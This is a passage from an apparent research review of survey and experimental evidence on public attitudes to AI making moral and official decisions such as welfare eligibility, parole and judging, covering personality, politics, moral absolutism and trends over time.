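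Two items in the AIAI come closer to moral decisions. One asks whether people trust AI to make fair and transparent decisions that affect them or others, but trusting AI is different from thinking it should be allowed to decide. The other asks whether they would hate the idea of AI making judgements, which could mean anything from filtering spam to sentencing someone for burglary.

Jaime Banks's perceived moral agency scale, published in 2019, measures how far people think a machine can tell right from wrong and how far they think it merely follows its programming. Someone could believe that a machine understands right and wrong and still think it should not have the authority to sentence anyone, so the scale measures a possible reason for acceptance rather than acceptance itself. Scales of moral repugnance towards AI come closer to measuring principled objections.

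Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked a more direct question in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018). They gave Americans 18 scenarios and asked who should make the decision in each, on a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". In one, a new country had to choose how to set prison sentences after a revolution. This is close to asking about acceptance of AI in a moral role. But they averaged the answers across all 18 scenarios, including ones about choosing advertisements and setting a car's following distance, so most of their results describe a general preference for computers or humans.

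General attitudes to AI predict some reactions to particular systems. Scores on the ATTARI-12 correlated at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants and at 0.68 with attitudes to robots. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) found that the ten-item version predicted how comfortable people were with seven types of AI application. Luque-Reca and colleagues found that AIAS-4 scores modestly predicted Spanish students' use of AI tools. The best comparison with a moral role is Nyilasy and colleagues' experiment on a company's ethical rules, where general attitudes accounted for about 17% of the variation.

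Attitudes also carry over only partly from one area to another. In the ATTARI-WHE survey, people's scores for healthcare and education correlated at 0.51, so one accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The correlations with work were higher, at 0.64 for healthcare and 0.69 for education. A German who dislikes AI in hospitals will probably dislike it in schools too, but there are many exceptions. The scale doesn't cover courts or benefits offices.

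People can also like AI in an area of life but dislike specific uses of it there. In *Attitudes, experiences, and usage intentions of artificial intelligence*, Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 1,098 German adults, apparently from the same survey. Employed respondents rated AI at work 2.38 out of 4 in general, but only 2.07 when the questions described specific applications, such as software that helps select employees, a gap of 0.63 standard deviations. In healthcare and education, the two ratings were about the same. A government that relied on general approval could therefore overestimate support for a particular system, especially one that judges people.

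### Personality and distrust

To find out who likes AI, Stein and colleagues gave the ATTARI-12 and several personality tests to 298 Americans on Mechanical Turk. The tests included measures of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and of conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that secret groups control events. A positive correlation in the table means that people with more of the trait tended to view AI more favourably.

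| Trait | Correlation (r) | Share of variation (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 5% |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | 5% |
| Openness to experience | 0.14 | 2% |
| Age | −0.12 | 1% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | Under 1% |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | Under 1% |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | Under 1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. For agreeableness, 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05, so differences in agreeableness account for about 5% of the differences in attitude. Together, the 11 traits in the full statistical model, including gender, narcissism and psychopathy, accounted for 14%. Only agreeableness, conspiracy mentality and age made a detectable contribution in that model.

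Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people trust others more and think more about a new technology's opportunities than its risks. Schepman and Rodway's 2022 study with the GAAIS supports only part of this. Agreeable people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks, but agreeableness was not among the traits the study linked to positive views of AI's benefits, so agreeable people may simply mind the risks less.

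The two studies had different results for extraversion. Schepman and Rodway found that introverts had more positive attitudes, perhaps because AI can let them avoid some interactions with people, while Stein and colleagues found no reliable link. The studies used different scales and samples, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Any effect is probably small. Sindermann and Montag, who used the ATAI, also found mostly small links between personality and attitudes to AI.

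The findings on distrust are more consistent. Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations were more negative about AI overall, while people who trusted others in general saw more benefits in it. This fits the result for conspiracy mentality. Stein and colleagues also cite earlier research that linked opposition to AI with distrust of science. Many people seem to judge AI partly by the organisations behind it.

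If so, some apparent resistance to AI may be resistance to whoever is using it. A man who believes that the government hides the truth from him may distrust a human benefits officer just as much as a computer, though none of these studies had people compare the two. His objection could matter a great deal to a government, but replacing the software with an official wouldn't answer it. Greater openness might not either. Stein and colleagues warn that people who believe in conspiracies may take attempts at transparency as further proof.

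### Gender, age and education

Women have less favourable attitudes to AI than men in some studies but not in others. Neither Stein and colleagues nor Krägeloh found a reliable difference. In the German population study, women and men had similar attitudes to specific applications, but women were less willing to use them, with a typical gap of 0.21 standard deviations. Women were also less willing in the 35-country survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues.

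The type of question may explain much of this, since the gaps are clearer in willingness to use AI than in general liking for it. It can't explain everything, because women also had more negative attitudes in a study of representative samples from six European countries, cited by Gnambs and colleagues, though the correlation was only about 0.10. Time may matter too, because the gender and education gaps in Switzerland widened after ChatGPT's release.

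Even with a gap of 0.21 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman will be more willing to use AI than a randomly chosen man about 44% of the time, if the answers follow a bell curve.

Age is a clearer example of how results can depend on what the AI is used for. Younger Americans had more positive attitudes in both the ATTARI-12 and AIAI studies. In the AIAI study, age correlated −0.20 with liking AI and 0.20 with disliking it. The German study found no notable age differences. In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, found that people aged 55 and over were more positive than younger adults about AI that detects cancer or recognises faces for the police, but more negative about chatbots such as ChatGPT and robots that help with care. Averaging attitudes across all four uses could suggest that age hardly matters.

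More educated people tend to be more favourable, but this again depends on the measure. In Krägeloh's sample, people with a postgraduate degree scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on liking AI than those who had not gone beyond high school, but the two groups did not reliably differ in how much they disliked it. Highly educated people may see more uses for AI without worrying about it any less. In Germany, education was linked to more favourable attitudes only for AI at work, with gaps of 0.15 standard deviations for AI in general and 0.20 for specific applications.

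Ethnic differences in attitudes can reverse from one use of AI to another. White participants in Krägeloh's American study disliked AI more than Black participants did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In Britain, Black people were more likely than others to see benefits in chatbots but less likely to see them in police facial recognition. Sippy and colleagues connect this view of facial recognition with evidence that the technology is biased against people from ethnic minorities. People who have more to lose from one use of AI may have good reason to reject it while welcoming other uses.

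### Political outlook

The British data come from a survey for the 2025 British Social Attitudes report. The report compares its results with those of a 2023 survey, so respondents answered after ChatGPT's release. They rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI, and the researchers subtracted concern from benefit. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a negative score means concern outweighs benefit.

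Sippy and colleagues divided respondents into thirds on two political scales, one from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian (roughly, from an emphasis on personal freedom to an emphasis on social order). The table compares the outer thirds, with about 1,080 people in each.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
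| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing the risk of cancer from a scan | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The largest gaps are over welfare and policing, where the state uses AI to exercise power over people. Politics made almost no difference to views of cancer detection. Comparing only the outer thirds makes the divisions look larger than they are across the whole population. After adjusting for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, the researchers still found most of the links with political outlook, but describe them as fairly weak.

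A general scale would hide most of these differences. Averaged over all eight uses, authoritarians were only about 0.2 points more positive than libertarians, but they were 0.9 points more positive about facial recognition and 0.5 points less positive about driverless cars.

People's reasons also differed. Asked about AI that determines welfare eligibility, 23% of the left-wing group worried that it would discriminate and 43% that it would be inaccurate, compared with 8% and 28% of the right-wing group. Better software might reduce both worries, since they are about results. However, respondents chose their concerns from a list, and the examples the researchers give don't include the belief that a machine should never make such a decision.

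Some of the disagreement may be about welfare and policing rather than AI. Sippy and colleagues suggest that right-wing people may like automated welfare decisions because they expect stricter enforcement of the rules, and that authoritarians may support facial recognition however the police carry it out. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about officials who apply the same rules with the same results. If the political gap remained, it would reflect views about welfare and policing, but if it disappeared, AI would be the more likely cause.

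American findings seem to contradict the British ones. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward, among others, as evidence that conservatives in the United States tend to see AI as risky but to oppose regulating it. Kramer and colleagues found no reliable link between conservatism and preferring computers or humans, but they tested this on only 98 Americans.

These studies differ in country, date and question. A conservative can see AI as risky and still think its benefits outweigh the risks, which would count as a positive score in the British survey. What the AI is used for probably matters too, since the direction of the difference changes even within that survey. It is therefore too broad to say that conservatives resist AI, or that they favor it.

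### Moral values, familiarity and religion

Kramer and colleagues used three small surveys to look for a link between people's moral values and their objections to AI making moral decisions. In the first survey, people who considered being moral more important to their identity were more willing to leave decisions to computers, but the second survey did not find this. In the second, people who put more weight on purity and authority in their moral judgements also preferred computers more, but the third survey did not find that link.

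With many traits and few participants, some links will appear by chance. Small surveys also miss real links. If the true correlation were 0.22, like the strongest in the table above, a survey of 98 people would miss it about four times in ten. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against any link. Earlier research cited by Stein and colleagues did link egalitarian values with negative attitudes to AI, which would fit the British left's worries about discrimination.

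Familiarity was a better predictor. In 16 of the 18 scenarios in the second survey, people who knew more about computers making a particular decision were more likely to prefer a computer for it. In the third survey, this was true in only 7. To test whether information could change preferences, the researchers then asked 177 participants to read an article about kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap them. Their preferences moved about half a point towards computers on what the paper describes as a five-point scale.

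The shift appeared even when the article didn't mention that computers already organise some exchanges or that they might do it better. Understanding the task may have been enough to change opinions, perhaps because matching donors then looked more like a calculation. But participants gave their opinions just before and just after reading, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment also dates from 2018 or earlier, when few people had used capable AI.

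There is less evidence on religion. Stein's and Krägeloh's teams did not include it as a predictor, and neither did the British analysis. Zheng and colleagues found that religious Americans are more open to moral advice from AI, but this doesn't show whether they would accept an AI judge.

### Why a trait can't identify an objector

Even a reliable difference between groups is a poor guide to individuals. Conspiracy mentality was one of the strongest predictors of opinion of AI in the American study, with a correlation of −0.22. If answers follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average conspiracy mentality would have a below-average opinion of AI, compared with about 43% of people with below-average conspiracy mentality. An official who used conspiracy mentality to guess who has a below-average opinion of AI would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing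 a coin.

Combining all 11 traits in the model would raise this to about 62%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers fitted the model to the same people whose attitudes it was predicting, and models usually predict less accurately for new people.

Larger group differences are also a poor guide to which individuals object. In the British survey, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. That gap matters because it suggests that the group feels threatened. But Black people make up roughly 4% of the population of England and Wales, and at that share they would be only about 6% of those concerned. An official who looked for objectors only in that group would miss nearly all of them, and would be wrong about 43% of the people in it. To find out which claimants object to an AI deciding their benefits, a government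 would have to ask them about that decision.

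## Objections that remain when AI performs better

Some people who don't want an AI to decide benefits claims worry about mistakes, while others object on principle. To tell them apart, researchers ask people to assume that AI is safer, better or cheaper than a person, then check whether they still object.

How much principled opposition researchers find depends a good deal on how they put the question.

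### Rating the same jobs twice

*Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, reports a survey of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant read official descriptions of ten occupations and judged whether AI should assist the people who do the job, and whether it should fully take over their core tasks. (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, reproduce the wording of these questions in *Morally Repugnant AI?*) Participants answered first for AI's current capabilities, then for an imagined AI that outperformed humans at the core tasks and cost much less.

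A majority supported full automation in 30% of the occupations with current AI, and in 58% with the better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude, in a passage quoted in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it works. Participants rated seven statements, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines", on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They called AI in an occupation morally repugnant if the average rating was above 4 by more than sampling error could easily explain, and morally permissible if it was reliably below 4. They called the remaining occupations ambivalent.

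People found it morally repugnant for AI to do about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Many of these jobs involve care, emotional work or spiritual leadership, and none involves deciding who goes to prison or who receives a benefit. Fraud examiners come closer to a moral role. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists them, with school psychologists, among the jobs that AI is increasingly able to do but that people morally object to it doing.

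### What a share of occupations leaves out

The rise from 30% to 58% is in the share of occupations that more than half of the raters would automate, not in the share of people who support automation. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a university reprint of a Harvard article, reports that 94% of respondents favour using today's AI to assist workers, but that figure is probably also a share of occupations.

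The difference matters because a small change in opinion can push many occupations past 50% support. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. A job whose support rose from 12 of 25 people to 13 when they imagined a better AI would join the 58%, while a job that rose from 5 supporters to 12 would not. With so few raters, chance also affects the results. If 45% of all Americans supported automating a job, a random group of 25 would show a majority in favour about three times in ten. Such errors partly cancel out over 940 occupations, so the overall rise is much more reliable than the result for any one job.

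Average repugnance scores hide disagreement in the same way. An occupation would average 3, and could count as permissible, if a third of raters gave it the maximum of 7 and the rest gave it 1. A government that automated the job on the basis of that average might then face firm opposition from one person in three. Equally, some people may see nothing wrong with an AI therapist, even though therapy is on the off-limits list.

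Not every refusal of a better AI is a matter of principle. Even in the advanced scenario, about 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, but only 12% were rated morally repugnant to automate. So in at least 30% of occupations, most people withheld support even though the average rater didn't clearly find automation wrong. The scenario made AI perform better and cost less, but it gave no assurance on two practical worries, whether displaced workers would find other jobs and whether anyone would answer for mistakes.

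The same people rated each job twice in a row, which may have encouraged some to change their answer because the question seemed to call for a change. Riley himself warns that people can easily approve of automation while it is hypothetical, and may be less comfortable once it starts happening.

People may judge AI task by task rather than by whole occupation. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One lecturer would use it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because then it "wouldn't be my contribution". Someone who rejects an AI judge might likewise accept software that schedules hearings or summarises evidence.

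### The test from genetically modified food

A survey that counts principled objectors has to ask each person whether anything would change their mind. Psychologists developed questions for this in research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. The questions became well known and controversial through work on genetically modified food.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans in June and July 2013, with a sample that matched the population in age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was simply that they did not oppose it. The others tested three features of a moral conviction:

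- **Consequence insensitivity:** it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
- **Quantity insensitivity:** allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
- **Universalism:** it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was not.

Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 opposed genetic engineering. Scott and colleagues called 366 of them absolutists because they agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits.

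A later study by the same researchers, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), found even higher proportions among 1,599 people in three countries. They had presented closely matching figures at a conference in November 2019, in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), so the answers are probably at least seven years old. The table combines the two sources for the later surveys.

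| Survey | Opposed | Opposed whatever the risks and benefits | Absolutists as a share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| United States, by 2019 | 65% | 53% | 81% |
| Germany, by 2019 | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| France, by 2019 | 91% | 85% | 93% |

It is hard to believe that 85% of French people would still demand a ban if a modified crop ended famine and harmed nobody. People also readily say that other things should be banned whatever the benefits. In the 2013 survey, 72% said this about fishing that kills dolphins. Agreeing with such a statement shows strong disapproval, but the consequences may still matter to the people who agree.

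### Applying the test to AI

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Yoel Inbar (from the food studies) and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans the same kind of questions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed the use of AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents showed all three features of a moral conviction. Michael Inzlicht, who heads the laboratory, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralise AI are "a minority".

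"Most opponents" can mean very different shares of the population. If 6% of people oppose an application and just over half of them say that nothing would change their minds, firm objectors make up about 3% of the population. If 44% oppose it and nearly all of them say this, firm objectors make up more than 40%.

An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four applications, including legal AI, AI-generated art and AI companions. Most opponents of these three disregarded the possible risks and benefits. Because this finding describes only opponents, it doesn't establish how many Americans oppose legal AI, beyond the broad range of 6% to 44%. "Legal AI" could also mean software that drafts contracts or software that sentences people. The result is therefore a reason to expect some principled opposition to AI judges, but a poor basis for estimating how much.

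The researchers also tested whether opposition to each application was a separate attitude. A single latent factor described the answers best, so people who moralised one application tended to moralise the others. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI, and in the early version of the paper they suggested that people feel it first and find reasons for it afterwards.

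The factor can't establish that order, because a general distrust of technology companies, or a fear of losing work to machines, could also make the same people object to AI art, companions and lawyers. The finding fits the German survey in which attitudes to AI at work, in healthcare and in education were correlated. It is also compatible with the large differences Friis and Riley found between occupations. Nearly everyone may find an AI priest worse than an AI cashier, even if the people who object most to one also object most to the other.

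Public debate may encourage this general view. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024 used moral language at levels comparable to headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. One version of the paper reports that this language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Readers may not share the journalists' moral tone, however.

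### Whether "never" is a reliable forecast

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argue that the food study measured absolutism only by asking people to predict their own views in a hypothetical situation. People often don't know why they hold a moral view and are bad at predicting how they would react in a very different world. For example, people will say that child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits, but they say so because it harms children, and they probably can't imagine a version that doesn't.

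A prisoner's mother who says that a computer should never decide parole, "no matter how great the benefits", may likewise be refusing to believe that a computer could judge her son well. Such disbelief might also explain why a higher success rate had no detectable effect when Bigman and Gray's participants rated a medical computer on its own.

Gray and Schein also reanalysed the food data and found that perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support for restricting modified food. If absolutists ignored harm, the two should have been unrelated. The link was slightly stronger among absolutists than among other participants (a coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41).

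This is a serious problem for the claim that consequences don't matter to these people, but doesn't refute it. Everyone in the absolutist group had already agreed to a prohibition. Their support for five particular regulations still varied, and someone can think a practice wrong in itself while wanting tougher rules the more dangerous it seems. Moral opposition can also produce the belief in danger. Hingston and Noseworthy (2018), in *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to Genetically Modified Foods*, report that consumers' moral opposition to these foods causes them to discount the benefits. An opponent may therefore disbelieve the researcher's stipulation because she already thinks the practice wrong.

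The critics and the food researchers also disagreed about which emotion underlies the opposition. Scott and colleagues found that absolutists were more disgusted by modified food than other opponents were (5.48 against 4.42 on a nine-point scale), and they regard disgust as a sign of a moral objection that evidence won't change. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, distinguished the urge to gag from a tendency to feel creeped out, and found that only the tendency to feel creeped out predicted absolutist opposition. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, add that modified food mostly makes people worried and suspicious.

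This dispute matters for AI because people usually worry about something that might happen. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* develops the same view into a consequence-based account, in which people oppose modified food because they think it is unsafe and has little value. If opposition to AI judges works the same way, a long record of good decisions might reduce it, even among people who now say that nothing could.

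Trying to change people's minds is a more direct test than studying correlations. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to think of counterexamples to their own protected values, which had some effect. In the 2019 food study, between 9% and 31% of absolutists changed their minds after reading a counter-argument. A moral counter-argument worked better than arguments about other subjects, such as safety.

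Some of those changes may have come from careless answering. In the 2013 survey, 56 of 859 people contradicted themselves within the same short set of questions, agreeing both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited whatever its benefits. Still, if a single argument can move up to 31% of absolutists, "never" is too strong a description of their position. But at least 69% held firm against each argument, and arguments about safety had little effect, which suggests that figures on an AI's accuracy might persuade few of its firmest opponents.

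### Practical reasons and conditions for agreement

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed participants' explanations and found that people who moralise AI mostly give practical reasons for opposing it. These people may feel that AI is wrong and justify that feeling with whatever respectable argument is available. Or they may mean what they say, and the agree-or-disagree statement made their opposition seem more absolute than it is.

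The wording of a survey question can prompt people to name conditions for changing their minds. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 Americans whether various AI systems should be developed, then had them complete a sentence about when they would change their answer. Anyone who had rejected an AI lawyer, for example, had to fill in the condition under which it should be developed. Almost everyone named a condition, and hardly anyone replied that nothing would change their mind.

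That format pushes answers in the opposite direction from the food study's. In the food study, disagreeing with "no matter how great the benefits" can feel like abandoning a value, whereas leaving a sentence unfinished can feel like failing to answer. The same person could easily agree that AI should never decide legal cases and later write down the circumstances in which it should. The studies also differed in their samples and topics, so comparing them doesn't show how much the format matters, but their results differ enough that no single percentage of "principled objectors" deserves much confidence.

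When people said what would change their minds about an AI system, 53% of responses mentioned how well the system worked, 42% its effects on society, and 32% how people would use it. These figures include people who favoured a system and said what would turn them against it, and a response could fall into more than one group. Among people who had rejected a system, effects on society came up most often, so making the AI more accurate would leave many of their concerns unaddressed.

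One participant would accept an AI that interviews applicants for government programmes as long as it only read and screened the applications and made no decisions. This person still objects to AI making the decisions, although a researcher could record the condition as openness to persuasion. A benefits office could meet the condition by having an official decide, but not by making the AI more accurate.

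Mun and colleagues also classified the reasons by whether they weighed costs and benefits or applied a rule, such as that a task needs a human. They used an OpenAI model to do this and checked its classifications against ones made by people. Rules appeared in 22% of responses about the AI lawyer and 30% of those about an AI schoolteacher, the two systems that participants were least willing to see developed. About 52% were in favour of developing the AI lawyer.

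People can also agree with a principled-sounding statement for practical reasons. In their military survey, Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition partly by agreement that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Someone who objects to such weapons because they would kill too many civilians could agree with both statements. The researchers note that testing for objections that depend on results would require questions that vary performance, legality or civilian harm.

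### Moral objections and later behaviour

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested behaviour, inviting participants from two of their surveys back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had moralised AI more in the earlier survey were more reluctant to use it. An increase of one standard deviation in moralisation was associated with 42% less AI use. In a bell curve, that increase is roughly the difference between an average person and someone who moralises AI more than 84% of people do.

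The 42% is a relative difference in AI use between people with different scores, not the share of people who refused to use AI or a drop in anyone's use over time. Its practical size depends on whether it applies to the rate of use or to the odds (the chance of using AI divided by the chance of not using it).

| Moralization score | Use, if the rate falls by 42% per step | Use, if the odds fall by 42% per step |
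|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above | 29% | 37% |
| Two standard deviations above | 17% | 25% |

On either reading, the difference is substantial, though people who moralise AI strongly may still use it sometimes. The result is good evidence that moral opposition to AI affects behaviour, since these people gave up a benefit.

The result is weaker evidence that people object to AI on principle. People who merely dislike AI, or doubt that it can grade well, would also use it less and would probably score higher on moralization. Separating principle from dislike and doubt would require comparing people who dislike and distrust AI equally but moralize it to different degrees. The grading task came up to 573 days (about 19 months) after the questions, which suggests that whatever the questions measured lasts to some extent. But the task did not measure the attitude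 a second time, so the result is not direct evidence about rank-order stability or about whether the population's attitudes changed in the meantime.

The task also measured use of AI, not acceptance of its authority over other people. A teacher might refuse to grade with AI because it feels like cheating, yet have no objection to a court using it.

### A trial with AI judges

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) is a registered trial about that authority, with a sample of about 1,500 American adults. Fieldwork was planned for 15 to 29 May 2026. The registration of 18 May lists the trial as still in development and contains no results.

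The design deals with several of the problems above. Each participant considers either AI judges or autonomous weapons, and either a fully autonomous system or one in which a human authorises or can override each decision. Participants first choose between the existing human system and the AI system, with no stated difference in results. Preferring the human system at this stage is close to AI aversion as psychologists define it. The AI system then improves in steps, from 1% better up to 30%, and up to 100% for participants who still prefer the human system. Participants do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost.

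Someone who accepts an AI judge once it treats different groups 20% more equally has a practical objection that better performance can overcome. Chan and Kurtis use the term "never-switcher" for someone who rejects the AI at every step of improvement on every measure. If human oversight greatly reduces the number of never-switchers, then much of the apparent opposition to AI judges is opposition to letting them decide alone. The trial also asks participants about accountability, human dignity and whether the process matters as well as the outcome. Their answers may help explain why never-switchers refuse.

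Participants still have to believe in the improvements, so someone who never switches could simply doubt that any AI judge will ever be 100% better. The researchers therefore add a choice with money at stake. They set aside $100 for an organisation that opposes AI in the participant's area, and participants can cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double the donation. Keeping it at $100 earns the largest bonus, 75 cents, while doubling it earns nothing, so a committed opponent has to give up money to support the cause. But only one participant's choice will count. With 1,500 people taking part, doubling the donation costs each of them a twentieth of a cent on average, so they can express a conviction for almost nothing.

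## Whether attitudes last over time

Most surveys that track opinions of AI use a new sample each time. Panel surveys, which follow the same people, are rarer, but only they can show whether individuals have kept their views.

Surveys that draw a new sample each time can hide many individual changes of opinion. Suppose 24 people in 100 reject AI judges one year and 30 do the next. The original 24 may have kept their view while six others joined them, or all 24 may have changed their minds while 30 others came to reject AI judges. The surveys would give the same percentages either way.

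### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The best before-and-after comparison for moral decisions comes from Switzerland. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 adults between 20 January and 12 February 2022, and a new sample of 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the population in age, gender, language region, education and political orientation. Respondents judged seven decisions: releasing a prisoner, ending a therapy, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, granting a loan, setting an insurance premium and identifying fake news. The table shows the average answers across all seven.

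| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How acceptable is it for an AI to decide? | Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| | Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| | Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| | Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| | Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Who should decide? | Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| | Human with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| | AI with human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
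| | AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Outright rejection grew by six percentage points and the milder "rather not acceptable" fell by one, but the average answer, scored from 1 to 5, fell only from about 2.77 to 2.60, or 0.13 standard deviations. The percentages are shares of answers rather than of people. The share of people who would refuse AI in all seven decisions can't be larger than 30% and is probably much smaller, because acceptance varied widely between decisions. Prisoner release, ending a therapy and hiring had the lowest acceptance in both years.

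Some groups moved further than others, as the average ratings for AI making a medical diagnosis show.

| Group | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |

The differences over ending a therapy were larger. The share of French speakers who wanted a human to decide alone rose from 30% to 56%, while among German speakers it rose from 28% to 32%.

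Baumann and colleagues conclude that existing gaps widened, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall fall. They often infer that a gap widened because one group's change was statistically significant and the other's wasn't, which doesn't establish that the two changes differed. The gender gap over diagnosis grew by 0.11 points, but the paper's standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.15 points, so the growth could easily be chance. The education gap over loans grew from 0.25 to 0.53 points. This is the clearest case among many comparisons, and it is about the limit of what chance would usually produce. The jump among French speakers is harder to explain by chance. On average across all seven decisions, gender made no reliable difference in either year.

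### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two surveys, and is a plausible cause of the fall. Swiss news coverage of AI surged, and by the second survey 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. But ChatGPT reached the whole country at once, so its effect can't be measured against a comparable group of Swiss people without it. Other things also happened in that year and a half, such as the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023, which may have affected how people felt about loan decisions of any kind. And two surveys can't show whether acceptance was already falling before ChatGPT came out.

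Respondents may also have understood "AI" differently in 2023 than in 2022. Both questionnaires opened with the same description, which included examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars and an instruction to ignore science-fiction machines, but by 2023 many people probably thought of chatbots anyway. If so, a respondent could reject "AI" in 2023 without changing her mind about the technology she would have accepted in 2022.

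A panel study could have narrowed down the explanations by comparing how much opinions changed among people who tried ChatGPT and people who didn't. The comparison still would not have been conclusive, because enthusiasts were probably quicker to try ChatGPT.

### Trends before and since

Attitudes to automation were already becoming less favourable in parts of Europe years before ChatGPT. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 European Union countries, using new samples in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. General opinion of robots fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the five years. At that pace, it would have fallen by about 0.06 in the time between the two Swiss surveys, nearly half of the Swiss decline. The comparison is rough because the study didn't include Switzerland and measured opinions of robots,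 not of AI that decides on parole.

The decline also depended on the robot's job. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents' comfort with a robot assisting at work fell from 5.1 to 4.2, and nearly all of the drop came after 2014. Their comfort with having a robot operate on them started much lower, at 2.9, and rose slightly to 3.2.

The trend also did not appear in every country. Average opinion of robots fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden, one of the countries where people liked robots most, but hardly changed in Italy or Portugal.

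Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in an annual series on general feelings about AI, covering 32 countries, finds that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This makes ChatGPT a more likely cause of the Swiss change, because a Swiss bank or a slow slide that began in 2012 can't easily explain a sudden shift in many countries at once. However, the questions in the Swiss and Ipsos surveys differ.

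American opinion has been less steady. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Two surveys alone could therefore suggest either almost no change or a sharp turn against AI, depending on the years compared.

Young adults changed the most, and the gap between them and older adults reversed within three years. In 2023, 30% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, ten points below the national figure. By 2026, 47% thought so, eight points above the national figure. Many individuals must have changed their minds, because newcomers to the age group can't account for much of the rise. About a quarter of the people in the group in 2026 had been too young for it in 2023, and if the rest had stayed at 30%, nearly all of the newcomers would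 have to think AI did more harm than good.

### What group averages imply about individuals

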